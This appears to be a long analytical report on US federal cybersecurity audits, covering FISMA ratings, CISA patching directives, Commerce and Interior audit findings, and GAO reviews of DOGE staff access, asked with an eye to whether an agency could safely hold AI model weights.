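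The tool failed because nobody had set it up to recognize those kinds of data. It relied on American number formats and on nearby keywords such as "credit card," and EPA did not regularly check that it worked. Model weights contain no such numbers or keywords, so a tool set up this way would probably not recognize them. The auditors did find that EPA's controls on stored data, including drive encryption and limits on copying to USB devices, were working. EPA agreed to fix the tool and planned to finish by May 30, 2026, but its inspector general had not verified the repair when the audit came out in July.

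The failed email test did not lower EPA's score for exfiltration defenses. The inspector general recorded the test in a separate comment on data protection and kept the exfiltration metric at level 4, because it had been at level 4 the year before and EPA OIG knew of no major changes. The form's term for this is "negative assurance," which auditors use for a conclusion based on seeing no sign of a problem instead of on new evidence that a control works. Seven core metrics kept their level 4 ratings based on the previous year's rating. Five of them are among the seven metrics most relevant to theft: patching, both kinds of multifactor authentication, data protection and exfiltration.

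OMB encourages inspectors general to use past evaluations where results have been stable, which saves effort. But a reader who saw only the score would think auditors had recently confirmed EPA's exfiltration defenses, when the one new test they ran had mostly failed. The comments beside each score are worth reading even when the score is high.

EPA's level 4 and SBA's level 5 for incident response are not comparable either. EPA's auditors tested only up to level 4, so no EPA metric could have scored higher. Small samples also limit what can be concluded from the ratings. For metrics that apply to individual systems, EPA's auditors chose one system, the agency's wide area network. SBA's auditors tested seven systems for most purposes. CIGIE's published audit of its own program (CIGIE, 2026) reached a favorable conclusion about the one system the auditors selected.

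### OMB's annual report and its incident totals

The OMB report that counts effective agencies also gives each agency a score out of 100, based on data that its chief information officer submits about the agency's own progress. In fiscal 2023, the 23 large civilian agencies averaged 87, and 12 of them scored 90 or above, up from one the year before. Inspectors general rated only eight large agencies effective that year. Both results can be accurate, because the score tracks the adoption of particular measures, such as encryption, while inspectors general evaluate how well the whole program runs. An agency that advertises a score in the nineties is probably citing this self-reported measure, not its inspector general's rating.

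The report also gives a total of 32,211 security incidents that agencies reported to CISA in fiscal 2023, which OMB described as a 9.9 percent increase from 29,319 in fiscal 2022. GAO gives a higher figure for 2022, 30,659, which it took from OMB's previous annual report, before OMB corrected the 2022 counts and categories. The 2023 total is only about 5 percent higher than that uncorrected figure.

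Agencies attributed the rise mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they track incidents. The severity data partly support this explanation. Incidents that OMB classes as minor rose by 5,396, more than the total increase, while those in the next class down, negligible, fell by 2,363. These two classes made up about 98 percent of incidents in fiscal 2023. OMB cautioned that the data cannot show whether overall risk rose or fell.

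Better classification also affected the counts. Incidents with an unknown or miscellaneous cause fell from 11,144 to 5,687, while phishing incidents rose from 3,011 to 6,198. Some of the increase in phishing may be attacks that agencies would previously have left unclassified. The largest category, with 12,261 incidents, was improper usage, in which an authorized user breaks the agency's rules. OMB inferred that many agencies can detect these violations but can't prevent them automatically. That gap is a concern for agencies that hold model weights, because an employee with legitimate access may be able to copy the weights without breaking in.

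Incidents of medium severity, however, rose from one to 31, and agencies declared 11 major incidents in fiscal 2023, compared with three that GAO listed for the year before. Totals also don't measure the importance of any one incident. In June 2023, a China-based attacker gained access to email at the State and Commerce departments by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's cloud software. Such an intrusion might add one or two to a count that also includes more than 3,000 lost or stolen devices. An agency that failed to notice a theft would add nothing to the count, so it would look safer than one that detected the theft.

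### Whether the metrics measure risk

Many of the people who use the metrics doubt that they measure security well. GAO surveyed the 24 large agencies and their inspectors general for its 2024 report. Half of the chief information officers' offices, and 10 of the 23 inspectors general who answered, said that the metrics do not always accurately show whether a program is effective. Fifteen of the 24 information offices and nine of the 24 inspectors general wanted more attention to risk and less to compliance. Both criticisms were more common among the information offices, whose programs are rated, than among the inspectors general who rate them.

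One agency described to GAO a hypothetical set of ten systems, nine of which are each a single encrypted server, while the tenth consists of 100,000 unencrypted devices that hold sensitive data. An agency with these systems could truthfully report that 90 percent of them encrypt stored data, although fewer than 1 percent of its devices do. A metric weighted by the sensitivity of the data would produce a very different figure. The example concerns metrics that agencies report themselves, but averaging inspectors general's scores can hide a weakness in the same way.

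Agency size also makes ratings harder to interpret. Officials told GAO that auditors tend to examine small agencies more thoroughly because they have fewer divisions. At large agencies, auditors concentrate on policies and have time for only limited testing in each division. Ten inspectors general and 11 information offices wanted metrics that account for agency size. If these officials are right, a large department's rating is weaker evidence about any one laboratory inside it than a small agency's rating is about its own systems. Commerce is one such large department, and GAO's tables show its programs below level 4 in every function for both years.

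GAO recommended that OMB tie the metrics to performance goals, account for workforce problems and agency size, and address risk adequately. It also recommended metrics on the causes of failure that inspectors general had identified, such as poor accountability. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. Its officials argued that separate metrics for agencies of different sizes would make results harder to compare, and that changing too many metrics at once would make it impossible to measure progress. They said the metrics exist to track the administration's priorities, and that a committee of agency security officials set up in December 2022 suggests improvements.

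OMB has since partly responded to its critics. Its fiscal 2025 instructions encourage inspectors general to consider the threats their agency faces and the practical effect of a weak control, instead of merely checking whether the control exists. This should produce better judgments about individual agencies, but it also gives evaluators more of the discretion that GAO criticized in 2022. GAO asked for ratings that are more consistent and that fit each agency's risks, and it is hard to achieve both. A reader concerned with a single agency that holds model weights can accept less consistency in exchange for a closer look at that agency's weaknesses.

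OMB and CIGIE said they would review the metrics again for fiscal 2026, and evaluations for that year have begun to appear. One that Treasury OIG commissioned on the Gulf Coast council covers April 2025 through March 2026, so half of that period falls in fiscal 2025. EPA's inspector general published scores from July 2025 almost a year later. The testing dates are therefore a better guide to how current a rating is than the fiscal year in its title.

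## Checking patching and the inventory of systems

Some audits examine repairs directly, by counting the days an agency took to fix flaws it knew about or by trying to exploit the flaws again after the agency has reported them fixed. A patching score in a FISMA evaluation, by contrast, does not show how long any particular flaw stayed open, and an inspector general may have carried it over from the year before, as EPA's did. The direct audits found late repairs at the Commerce and Veterans Affairs departments. At Commerce they also found incomplete repairs and many systems missing from the lists that repairs depend on.

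### From a published flaw to a fixed system

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its settings that an attacker can exploit. A patch is the vendor's fix. Suppose researchers discover that the file-sharing program on the imaginary agency's file server lets strangers read any file without a password. The vendor releases a patch and publishes the vulnerability under a CVE identifier, a standard number that everyone can use to refer to it.

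The agency has to match the flaw to its own equipment, which it can do only if its inventory shows that the server exists and runs that program. Agencies usually rely on a scanner, software that checks each machine on a list for known flaws. Staff then rank the flaw against others waiting to be fixed. They install the patch. If no patch exists yet, or installing it would break something, they isolate the server instead, for example by taking it off the internet. Finally, someone verifies the repair by trying the attack again.

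If the server is missing from the inventory, the scanner never checks it, so the people who rank and patch flaws never hear about it. The agency's statistics don't reveal the omission either. An agency that has patched 95 of the 100 servers on its list will report 95 percent, even if it owns another 50 that nobody listed. A wrong entry can do similar damage. If the inventory shows the server as internal when it is open to the internet, staff will rank the flaw too low.

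### The federal deadlines and how they changed in 2026

Until June 2026, two CISA directives set most of the patching deadlines for civilian agencies. *BOD 19-02*, issued in April 2019, covered serious flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-accessible systems. *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, covered flaws in a new catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA reasoned that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws, so agencies should fix those first. The patching company Automox puts the deadlines at 15 days under the first directive and roughly two weeks under the second. *BOD 22-01* required agencies to report their progress on the catalog but did not penalize those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

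On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced both with a single directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). In its announcement, CISA (2026) explained that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The new deadline depends on four questions: whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists all 16 combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

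| What an attack achieves | Not in catalog, not exposed | Not in catalog, exposed | In catalog, not exposed | In catalog, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial control, not automatable | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Partial control, automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Total control, not automatable | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
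| Total control, automatable | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker got in before the repair. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies can also meet the three-day deadline by disabling the vulnerable product or removing it from the internet.

None of the four questions is about the value of the data on the machine. Suppose an agency keeps model weights on an internal server, and someone publishes a flaw that gives an attacker total control of it. If nobody has yet seen the flaw used, the agency has 60 days to fix it, or until the next major upgrade if attackers can't automate the attack. During that time, an intruder who had already taken over an employee's laptop could use the flaw from inside the network. The directive allows agencies to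 patch sooner, and those that hold weights should do so.

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, but the agency has to work out which machines are exposed. If it mistakes an exposed server for an internal one, it will think it has 60 days, rather than three, to fix an unlisted flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and that gives them total control. The directive therefore requires agencies to tag their exposed machines and to confirm their lists of internet addresses every quarter.

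Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies had until August 9 to revise their procedures and must start following the new ones by December 7, 2026. It will be some time before auditors can show how well agencies comply. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory by the same date. The directive does not bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that support or run agency systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

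CISA has already set a patching deadline of a few days at least once this fall. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on October 27 that agencies had until October 29 to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that hackers were already exploiting the flaws, although the extent of successful attacks was unclear.

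A third directive, from September 2020, covers flaws that members of the public find. Each agency must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that sets out which systems outside researchers may test, which methods they may use and how to report what they find. The agency must also promise not to take legal action against them. CISA did not revoke this directive in June.

### What Commerce knew about its own systems

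Agencies collect much of their inventory data through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a government-wide program that began in 2012. CISA provides tools that find the devices on an agency's network and record their software, settings and known flaws. The results go to the agency's dashboard, and CISA can query them through its own. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-furnished equipment this way.

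The Commerce Department's inspector general tested the department's part of the program for *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management* (2024) and found large gaps in its data. Of the department's 117,576 assets, such as laptops and servers, 55 percent lacked data from vulnerability or discovery scans, 56 percent lacked at least one item of data on hardware, software or settings, and 35 percent had both gaps. CISA could see only about 45 percent of the department's assets through automated reports in an average quarter. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has about 30 percent of the department's assets, was sending no data because its managers first wanted proof that the data would be secure.

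The auditors also checked whether the department knew which system each device belonged to. It had linked devices to only 69 of its 303 systems, including 5 of the 32 high-impact ones. Without that link, someone who finds a flaw on a server can't readily tell whether the server belongs to a minor website or a critical system. In December 2022 the department ordered its bureaus to make these links, but it did not give them instructions until February 2024.

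NIST did much better on this test. It had linked devices to all 38 of its systems, more than half of the department's 69. The department-wide figure therefore makes NIST's records look worse than they are. Missing data in a central database also does not prove that a bureau has failed to patch its machines. Some of the errors arose in transmission. CISA's dashboards showed that nobody was scanning Commerce's assets for flaws, but the department's own data contained scan results. NIST and CISA's contractors corrected the fault after the auditors pointed it out.

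Other agencies have similar trouble with their data. In June 2025, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies in the monitoring program had problems combining data or ensuring its quality, and 16 had problems with their hardware inventories, such as devices that appeared twice. Seven agencies had to correct data by hand before using it for FISMA reporting, three of them every time.

GAO nevertheless found that the program was meeting two of its four goals, which were to reduce agencies' exposure to attack and to improve their response to incidents. Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies considered the program helpful for reducing exposure, and officials at 14 reported at least some improvement in incident response. GAO relied heavily on these opinions, so its finding is stronger evidence that agencies value the tools than that the tools reduce successful attacks. The program was only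 partly meeting its other two goals, which were to give the government a clearer view of its security and to simplify FISMA reporting. Twenty-one agencies had not fully set up the program's tools for network security and data protection, and several were waiting for guidance from CISA.

GAO made four recommendations and still listed all of them as open in May 2026. One was to set milestones for fixing data quality. The Department of Homeland Security accepted it but argued that data quality is a daily responsibility that does not suit milestones. The dispute has become more important since June, because agencies must now report their patching progress through the same dashboards. Until the data improves, an agency's compliance figure could be high partly because some devices are missing from the count.

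Commerce's list of systems open to public testing had gaps too. Its inspector general's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) examined the disclosure program between October 2024 and August 2025. The policy covered 64 websites, a list the department had not updated since 2022. The auditors compiled their own inventory and found another 22 websites and more than 500 publicly reachable internet addresses that did not belong to a website, none of which researchers had legal permission to test.

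The auditors used publicly available tools and found potential weaknesses on 18 of the 22 websites and exploitable ones at six unlisted sites or addresses. They also found a password to a bureau's system on a public website run by an outside company. The department disputed that it owned six of the websites and argued that it had followed CISA's template, which excludes vendors' systems. The auditors replied that the department owned the accounts and data on those sites, and that CISA's guidance had required policies to cover every internet-accessible system within two years of the directive. The 500 addresses are the bigger concern for an agency that holds weights, because they included network management services that an intruder could use to reach the protected part of the network.

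### How long known flaws stayed open

Commerce gives its bureaus 15 days to fix a publicly reported flaw with critical impact, 30 days for high impact and 60 for medium. Commerce OIG found that bureaus had missed these deadlines about 35 percent of the time since 2023. In 2024 they missed seven of 25 deadlines, three of the five for critical or high-impact flaws and four of the 20 for medium-impact flaws. One critical flaw stayed open for 62 days. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they don't suggest that bureaus fixed the most serious flaws first.

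The average repair time fell from 204 days for flaws reported in the second quarter of 2023 to 25 days for those reported in the last quarter of 2024. The auditors counted only cases that the department had closed, so the latest averages leave out any slow repairs still under way. The effect is probably small, because the program had closed more than 70 of the 77 reports it had accepted. The auditors blamed most of the delays on poor coordination among the researchers, the bureaus and a contractor that handled the reports.

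Veterans Affairs had a much larger set of flaws to fix. A 2022 law required it to hire an outside organization to test five high-impact systems, and it chose MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. MITRE delivered 442 findings between September 2023 and February 2024. According to GAO, the department reported that it had fixed 215 of them by October 2024 and 379 by July 2025. GAO's figures for each system add up as follows.

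| Risk level | Findings | Reported fixed by July 2025 | Department's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 | 60 days |
| Moderate | 155 | 135 | 90 days |
| Low | 258 | 217 | Set by the system's owner |

By July 2025, the two remaining high-risk flaws had been open for 17 to 21 months. The 20 moderate-risk flaws were also more than a year past their deadline. Department policy allows a late repair under an approved remediation plan, but officials did not always keep the plans current. In March 2025, the target date for one high-risk flaw was 15 months past. Officials attributed the delays to causes including funding, staffing and the move of a system.

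The total of 379 combines very different results from the five systems. The department reported fixing all 107 findings on one system but only 33 of 65 on another, for which its 2024 plan had set a target of January 2028. Someone assessing an agency that might hold weights should therefore ask for the figures for the particular system.

### Whether a "fixed" flaw is really fixed

GAO judged the Veterans Affairs data reliable enough to use, but the data is the department's own account of what it had done, and GAO did not retest the systems. The Commerce inspector general did retest, and could still reproduce 14 of 71 publicly reported flaws (20 percent) that the department had closed, even though the contractor had confirmed those repairs.

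Five of the 14 flaws still worked where the researcher had reported them, so the contractor's check had been wrong. The other nine worked elsewhere on the same website. A bureau had corrected the page named in the report without looking for the same mistake on other pages, and the contractor's job did not include looking for it. An attacker who read about the original flaw would have good reason to try the other pages.

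The 2024 audit found the same weakness at NIST, on the system that stores the department's monitoring data. That system is an attractive target because it holds a list of the department's unpatched flaws. A security assessment in September 2023 had identified a vulnerability there, and the tracking system showed it as resolved. Commerce OIG reported that the auditors could still exploit it because NIST had verified the repair on only one computer.

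NIST had also lost track of changes to the system. Its rules call for staff to request, test and approve each change, since a careless one can create a weakness that patching won't fix. When NIST replaced a device that controlled users' access to the internet, the new device applied the old rules differently and gave users much wider access than NIST intended. The auditors used that access to download attack tools. NIST's managers said they had tested the new device, though not together with all the related systems, and they had no record of the request, the tests or the approval. They corrected the error promptly once they heard of it.

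In a second case, the auditors exploited a weakness and found a day later that a change to a security policy had blocked them. NIST's managers had not made the change and could not find out who had, because the system did not keep the logs that department policy requires. The change happened to improve security, but an intruder with administrator privileges might have made a harmful one without being traced.

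The system was well defended against outsiders, and the auditors could connect to it only from the permitted locations. But with ordinary accounts that NIST gave them, they took full control of the virtual desktops through which people use the system. One of their methods relied on outdated software with known flaws. NIST's recent improvements kept the auditors from going further. They reported 11 weaknesses, eight of them critical or high, and the department accepted all of the recommendations.

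These findings concern a single system in 2024, and the laboratory that might hold model weights could run its own systems very differently. But the faulty network device is a warning for any agency that protects weights by blocking the server's connections to the internet, because a routine equipment change could remove the block without anyone noticing. The agency should retest the block after every change to the network.

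### More flaws and less time

The second step, learning of a flaw, has become harder since 2024. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which supplies severity ratings and lists of affected products that security teams use to decide which published flaws to fix. In May 2026, the Commerce inspector general concluded that NIST had not managed the database effectively, as Smith (2026) reported in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*. Unprocessed flaws began to pile up after a contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST said publicly that it expected to clear the backlog by September 2024 but had no realistic plan for doing so. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

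AI tools have since helped researchers find more flaws and attackers write working exploits faster, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* explains. The auditors warned in May that submissions to the database could pass 60,000 in 2026.

NIST responded in April by limiting which flaws it processes. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalog, in software that federal agencies use and in software the government has designated as critical, and it may leave the rest unscheduled. This change and CISA's decision to publish its own answers to three of the new directive's four questions should protect agencies from the worst effects of the backlog. The auditors found that NIST and CISA had duplicated each other's work on at least 21,000 flaws. Flaws in less common software, perhaps including some of the programs that load and run AI models, could still go unprocessed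 if NIST does not know that an agency uses the software.

The June directive is a reasonable response to the growing number of flaws, because it lets agencies postpone thousands of minor repairs and concentrate on a few urgent ones. It is less certain that three days is fast enough. According to figures CISA published with its 2021 directive, attackers first used 42 percent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, and half within two days. A repair on the third day would therefore come after the first attacks on about half of these flaws, and the figures predate current AI tools. The first attack on a flaw may hit someone else, but a capable group that wants one agency's files has good reason to strike before that agency installs the patch.

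Agencies may be unable to patch within three days anyway. Commerce's bureaus averaged 25 days in their best quarter. The median time to patch across organizations in general was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to figures from Verizon's annual breach report cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog. A shorter deadline does not give agencies the staff to meet it, and CISA has little power to compel an agency that falls behind.

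Few people need to reach a server that holds model weights, so an agency can disconnect it within hours of learning about a serious flaw and patch it afterwards, which a public website can't do. The agency needs an accurate inventory and someone with the authority to interrupt work on the server. A reader can ask the agency who that person is, how long the last few urgent patches to that server took, and who outside the patching team checked them.

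## Checking who can get in: passwords, privileges and insiders

An intruder with a working password doesn't need an unpatched flaw to get in, and an employee doesn't need one to copy files their job already lets them read. Access control covers who may reach a system and what they may do there. Auditors test it partly by trying to break in with weak passwords and partly by checking whether people's access matches what someone approved.

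### What auditors test, in order

Suppose the imaginary agency's file server now holds model weights, and a dozen researchers and three administrators can log in to it. The server first has to establish who each of them is, so every account should belong to one named person. If the three administrators share an account and one of them copies the weights, the log will show which account was used but not who used it. A written rule against sharing is weak evidence that nobody shares, so an auditor matches each account to an owner. The auditor also tests whether the passwords are easy to guess.

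The next step is multifactor authentication. Federal employees usually use a smart card with a chip that proves who they are after they enter a PIN. This method is phishing-resistant because a fake website can't trick the user into typing in something an intruder could reuse. The auditor should try to log in to the server without a card by every route, including remote access and old applications, because a failed attempt is much stronger evidence than a count of the cards the agency has issued.

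Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their job requires. Auditors compare each approved access request with the account's actual permissions, since the two can differ. For payment records or personnel files, an agency may worry most about who can change the data, but anyone who can read model weights can usually copy them, so limiting people to read-only access does little to prevent theft.

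Administrators should have an ordinary account for daily work such as email and a separate one with wider privileges for administration, so that a malicious attachment opened in the first can't run with the privileges of the second. To check this, auditors can use a complete list of privileged accounts, a record of who approved and reviewed each one, and activity logs to confirm that nobody browses the web from a privileged account.

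The agency has to remove access when someone leaves or changes jobs. Treasury's policy, for example, allows two business days for this. Auditors check by comparing the personnel office's list of departures with the dates the agency disabled the accounts.

### The Interior Department's passwords

The best-known federal password test is an audit that the Interior Department's inspector general published in January 2023. Computer systems normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. Hashes are hard to reverse, but anyone who has a copy can scramble millions of guesses the same way and look for matches. The auditors took the hashes for 85,944 active accounts and tested guesses against them on equipment that cost less than $15,000. Their word lists included dictionaries, government terms and passwords leaked in earlier breaches.

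The Interior Department's inspector general cracked 18,174 of the department's passwords, or 21 percent, most of them in the first 90 minutes. The cracked accounts included 288 with elevated privileges and 362 belonging to senior government employees. The most common password, Password-1234, was used on 478 accounts. It met the department's rules, which required a minimum length and a mix of character types but did not bar obvious passwords.

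An attacker would have had to steal the password hashes before getting into a fifth of Interior's accounts, and that usually requires already being inside the network. Without the hashes, they would have to guess at a login page, which is much slower because systems can lock an account after a few failures. But intruders commonly steal hashes once they have a foothold, and cracked administrator passwords could then have given them access to much more of the network.

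Multifactor authentication should have made the cracked passwords much less useful, but the auditors found that Interior had not consistently used it on 25 of its 28 high-value assets, the systems whose loss or compromise would do the most serious damage. Interior had also been slow to disable unused accounts and enforce limits on the age of passwords, which left more than 6,000 additional accounts exposed. The audit is nearly four years old, so its numbers don't show how good Interior's defenses are today. The test is still useful, and a host could run it on its own accounts in a few days.

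### Strong smart-card login with passwords still working beside it

Interior's employees had carried smart cards for years when the auditors cracked their passwords. An agency can truthfully report that nearly all of its staff log in with cards while thousands of passwords still work. The report describes how people normally log in, but an intruder can use any method the system accepts.

The passwords survive for several ordinary reasons. The card may unlock an employee's laptop while an older application on it still asks for a username and password. The employee's account in the central directory may keep a password for such applications, even if the employee has forgotten it. Help desks often allow passwords temporarily for people who have lost their cards, and someone has to remember to end the exception. Programs that run unattended, such as nightly backups, can't insert a card and enter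 a PIN, so they have their own accounts, often with wide privileges and passwords that nobody has changed in years.

All 15 people on the imaginary server might log in with cards every day, and the agency could report 100 percent card use. But if the backup program's account can read the weights and accepts a password from anywhere on the network, an attacker could still steal the files by guessing that password. It would be more useful for a host to check which accounts can reach the weights without a card.

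Recent FISMA audits need to be read with the same care. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) reports that the Office of Personnel Management has strong multifactor authentication for ordinary users, including those who connect remotely. It also found that the agency's public-facing systems consistently support phishing-resistant methods, though a system that supports these methods can still accept weaker ones. The auditors rated identity and access management at level 3, higher than the program's overall level 2.

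The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was weaker at recording what people did after they logged in. Its inspector general examined 55 systems and found that 19 did not meet the basic logging requirements then in force. OPM was apparently better prepared to stop an outsider with a stolen password than to work out what a legitimate user had copied.

The Education Department had the opposite pattern. In Education Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (2025), an accounting firm rated nine of the department's ten domains at level 4 or higher. The exception was identity and access management, which averaged 3.33. At least one of that domain's three core metrics, which cover multifactor authentication and administrators' accounts, must have been at level 3 or below. Two of the five systems the firm tested exist to manage identities,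 which makes the low score more convincing.

Privileged access to databases can be a weak point even when ordinary logins are sound. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) examined the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which issues most of the government's payments. The bureau had no written procedure for changing people's access to the database behind its main domestic payment system. An official told the auditors that staff generally understood the procedure. Even if they did, an auditor can't test changes against an unwritten procedure, and the bureau could lose that knowledge when staff leave. The bureau responded that it had since moved the database and adopted a standard written procedure, but the auditors had not yet verified this.

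### When the user has permission

Most of these safeguards separate people who have permission from people who don't. An authorized insider has a valid card, an approved account and a reason to be on the system. To stop an insider from taking files, an agency has to limit how much any one user can reach, watch for unusual copying, and hold users accountable for what they do.

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) documents in unusual detail a recent test of those measures at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, covering January 20 to April 11, 2025. An executive order of January 20 created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), told agencies to set up DOGE teams, and directed agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified systems. Treasury appointed two DOGE team employees to study the bureau's payment processes and flag foreign aid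 payments for review. Because they had official assignments and approved access, the audit is mainly evidence about how the bureau controls a trusted user with broad access.

The first employee, whom GAO calls employee A, never had an account. Bureau staff opened payment systems and showed employee A whatever data the employee requested. This "over the shoulder" access left no log entries tied to the employee, and the bureau could not list the systems involved. A shared password causes the same problem, because the log records the account but not who used it.

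Employee B could view, copy and print data in three payment systems and read copies of the source code for three systems. The bureau had approved read-only access, but on January 31 an administrator mistakenly gave the employee permission to change data in the Secure Payment System. According to Treasury officials, the requester had amended the request several times, and the last entry specified "read/write" access. Staff corrected the error the next day. GAO found that the employee had not used the system in the meantime, and it found no evidence of changes to the data.

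To judge the bureau's handling of employee B, GAO selected 14 controls from NIST's catalog.

| Control area | Fully implemented | Partially implemented | Not implemented | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System access | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| System integrity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidentiality of information | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring of use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The technical controls did fairly well. The bureau blocked unauthorized software on its laptops, encrypted their drives, and collected and reviewed logs. The failures were mostly in the administrative steps that go with having an account. Employee B received a laptop without signing the bureau's security rules. Security officials later saw the laptop and assumed the employee had signed, since staff normally have to sign to get one. The employee also left without completing the required security training. Officials replied that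 the policy allows 60 days to complete it and that the employee had left before then.

When employee B resigned on February 6, the bureau removed access the same day, well within its deadline. Nobody held an exit interview or had the employee sign the rules for protecting data after leaving. The bureau considered these steps Treasury's job because Treasury employed the person. Treasury agreed, but had not done them. Removing an account promptly is necessary, but it doesn't recover anything the person has already copied.

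### The spreadsheet that left by email

On January 30, 2025, employee B emailed a spreadsheet to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. It listed the names of more than 350 people whom the US Agency for International Development had paid, and the amounts. The employee had neither encrypted the file as the rules required nor got approval to send it.

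Employee B got the data from employee A, who had asked a member of the bureau's staff for the file and then forwarded it. Employee B's own access to the payment systems did not include any payment data until the next day. So a host could restrict logins to the weights server perfectly and still lose a copy because someone with access gave it to a colleague who asked. An auditor who checks only the list of accounts would not find that route.

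The bureau's DLP tool did not stop the email. Staff had set it up mainly to catch personal data going to recipients outside the federal government, and their daily review of outgoing email excluded messages to other agencies. They found the email only when they examined the employee's laptop after the resignation. Model weights are usually far too large to email, so this gap matters less to an agency that hosts them than the underlying assumption that transfers to other federal agencies need little checking.

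GAO recommended that the bureau either block such emails or review them. Treasury's lawyers had said it would be infeasible to review every email that sent unencrypted payment information to other agencies. That objection is reasonable for an agency that constantly exchanges payment data. An agency that holds model weights would have an easier task, because it should have very few legitimate reasons to send them anywhere.

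The bureau agreed with that recommendation and two others, on training and on checking that access matches what officials approved. It took no clear position on the remaining three. It argued that Treasury's manual already set the screening requirements, but GAO answered that the manual did not specify how much screening a person needs before seeing all federal payment data. The bureau also said that Treasury had since begun making its employees sign the rules, but GAO said it had received no documents showing the new process. Finally, the bureau argued that its exit procedures did not apply to Treasury employees, and GAO answered that the written procedures made no exception for them. By September 2026, the bureau had not implemented the recommendations, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a later report on other agencies.

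### Two verdicts on the same bureau

Treasury OIG examined the same systems over an overlapping period and called the bureau's controls "generally adequate." It found that staff had followed the procedures for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. It did not name DOGE, but its account of a Treasury employee who was mistakenly given write access and who emailed a spreadsheet matches GAO's account of employee B.

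The two auditors agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much they matter. The inspector general did not count the mistaken write access as a finding, because staff had caught it within a day and the employee had not used it. GAO treated it as a sign that the bureau had no process for comparing the access it grants with the access it approves. On the spreadsheet, the inspector general was somewhat more lenient toward the employee, who had tried to secure the file by adding a password and changing its extension. The bureau's email policy was also unclear about when names and similar details required encryption and approval.

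Both conclusions can be right, because a sample of 20 users shows how the bureau usually behaves, while GAO followed one person with unusually broad access who had skipped the normal onboarding. The second kind of audit is more useful for judging an agency that would hold model weights, because a single user with unusual access can copy them, and an agency is most likely to skip steps for a person who arrives suddenly with support from senior officials. But GAO's audit of one employee who stayed for 16 days doesn't show how the bureau treats its permanent administrators.

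### What remains disputed

The main allegation of data theft concerns the National Labor Relations Board. In April 2025 a member of its technology staff told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the board's case management systems and allowed possible foreign actors to take data. The board's officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, the day after that disclosure.

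GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), which has the same main title and publication date as the Treasury report, neither supports nor refutes the allegation about March. It covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two General Services Administration employees had agreements to work at the board as its DOGE team. GAO left out the earlier period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general, which was still open in April 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). The two employees asked for access to seven personnel systems, and the board approved access to two. One employee received permission to create accounts and purge documents, but neither ever collected a laptop, and GAO found no sign-ins in the logs.

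GAO's September 2026 report covered DOGE teams at six agencies. Four of the agencies acknowledged giving the teams access to more than 23 systems in total. GAO could not get enough information to determine how much access the team members had. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not answer its questions about access.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agencies gave different reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau confirmed access to eight systems and supplied some training records, but complained that GAO's requests placed an undue burden on its work. NOAA's general counsel questioned whether GAO had legal authority to audit at the request of a committee's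 ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained and protected the same kind of information in other cybersecurity audits.

Missing records don't prove that anyone misused data, and some of the agencies may have followed every rule. But a good FISMA rating doesn't make up for missing records. The Education Department's auditors rated its security program effective for the year ending in June 2025. During that year, the department told senators that a DOGE employee had access to two internal systems. GAO later learned that two of the DOGE team's six members had access, but it did not learn how much access they had.

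NOAA and NIST are both part of the Commerce Department. NOAA's refusal is not evidence about NIST's access controls, but anyone considering a Commerce bureau as a host should ask whether it would let GAO see the list of people who can read the weights and the logs of what they did.

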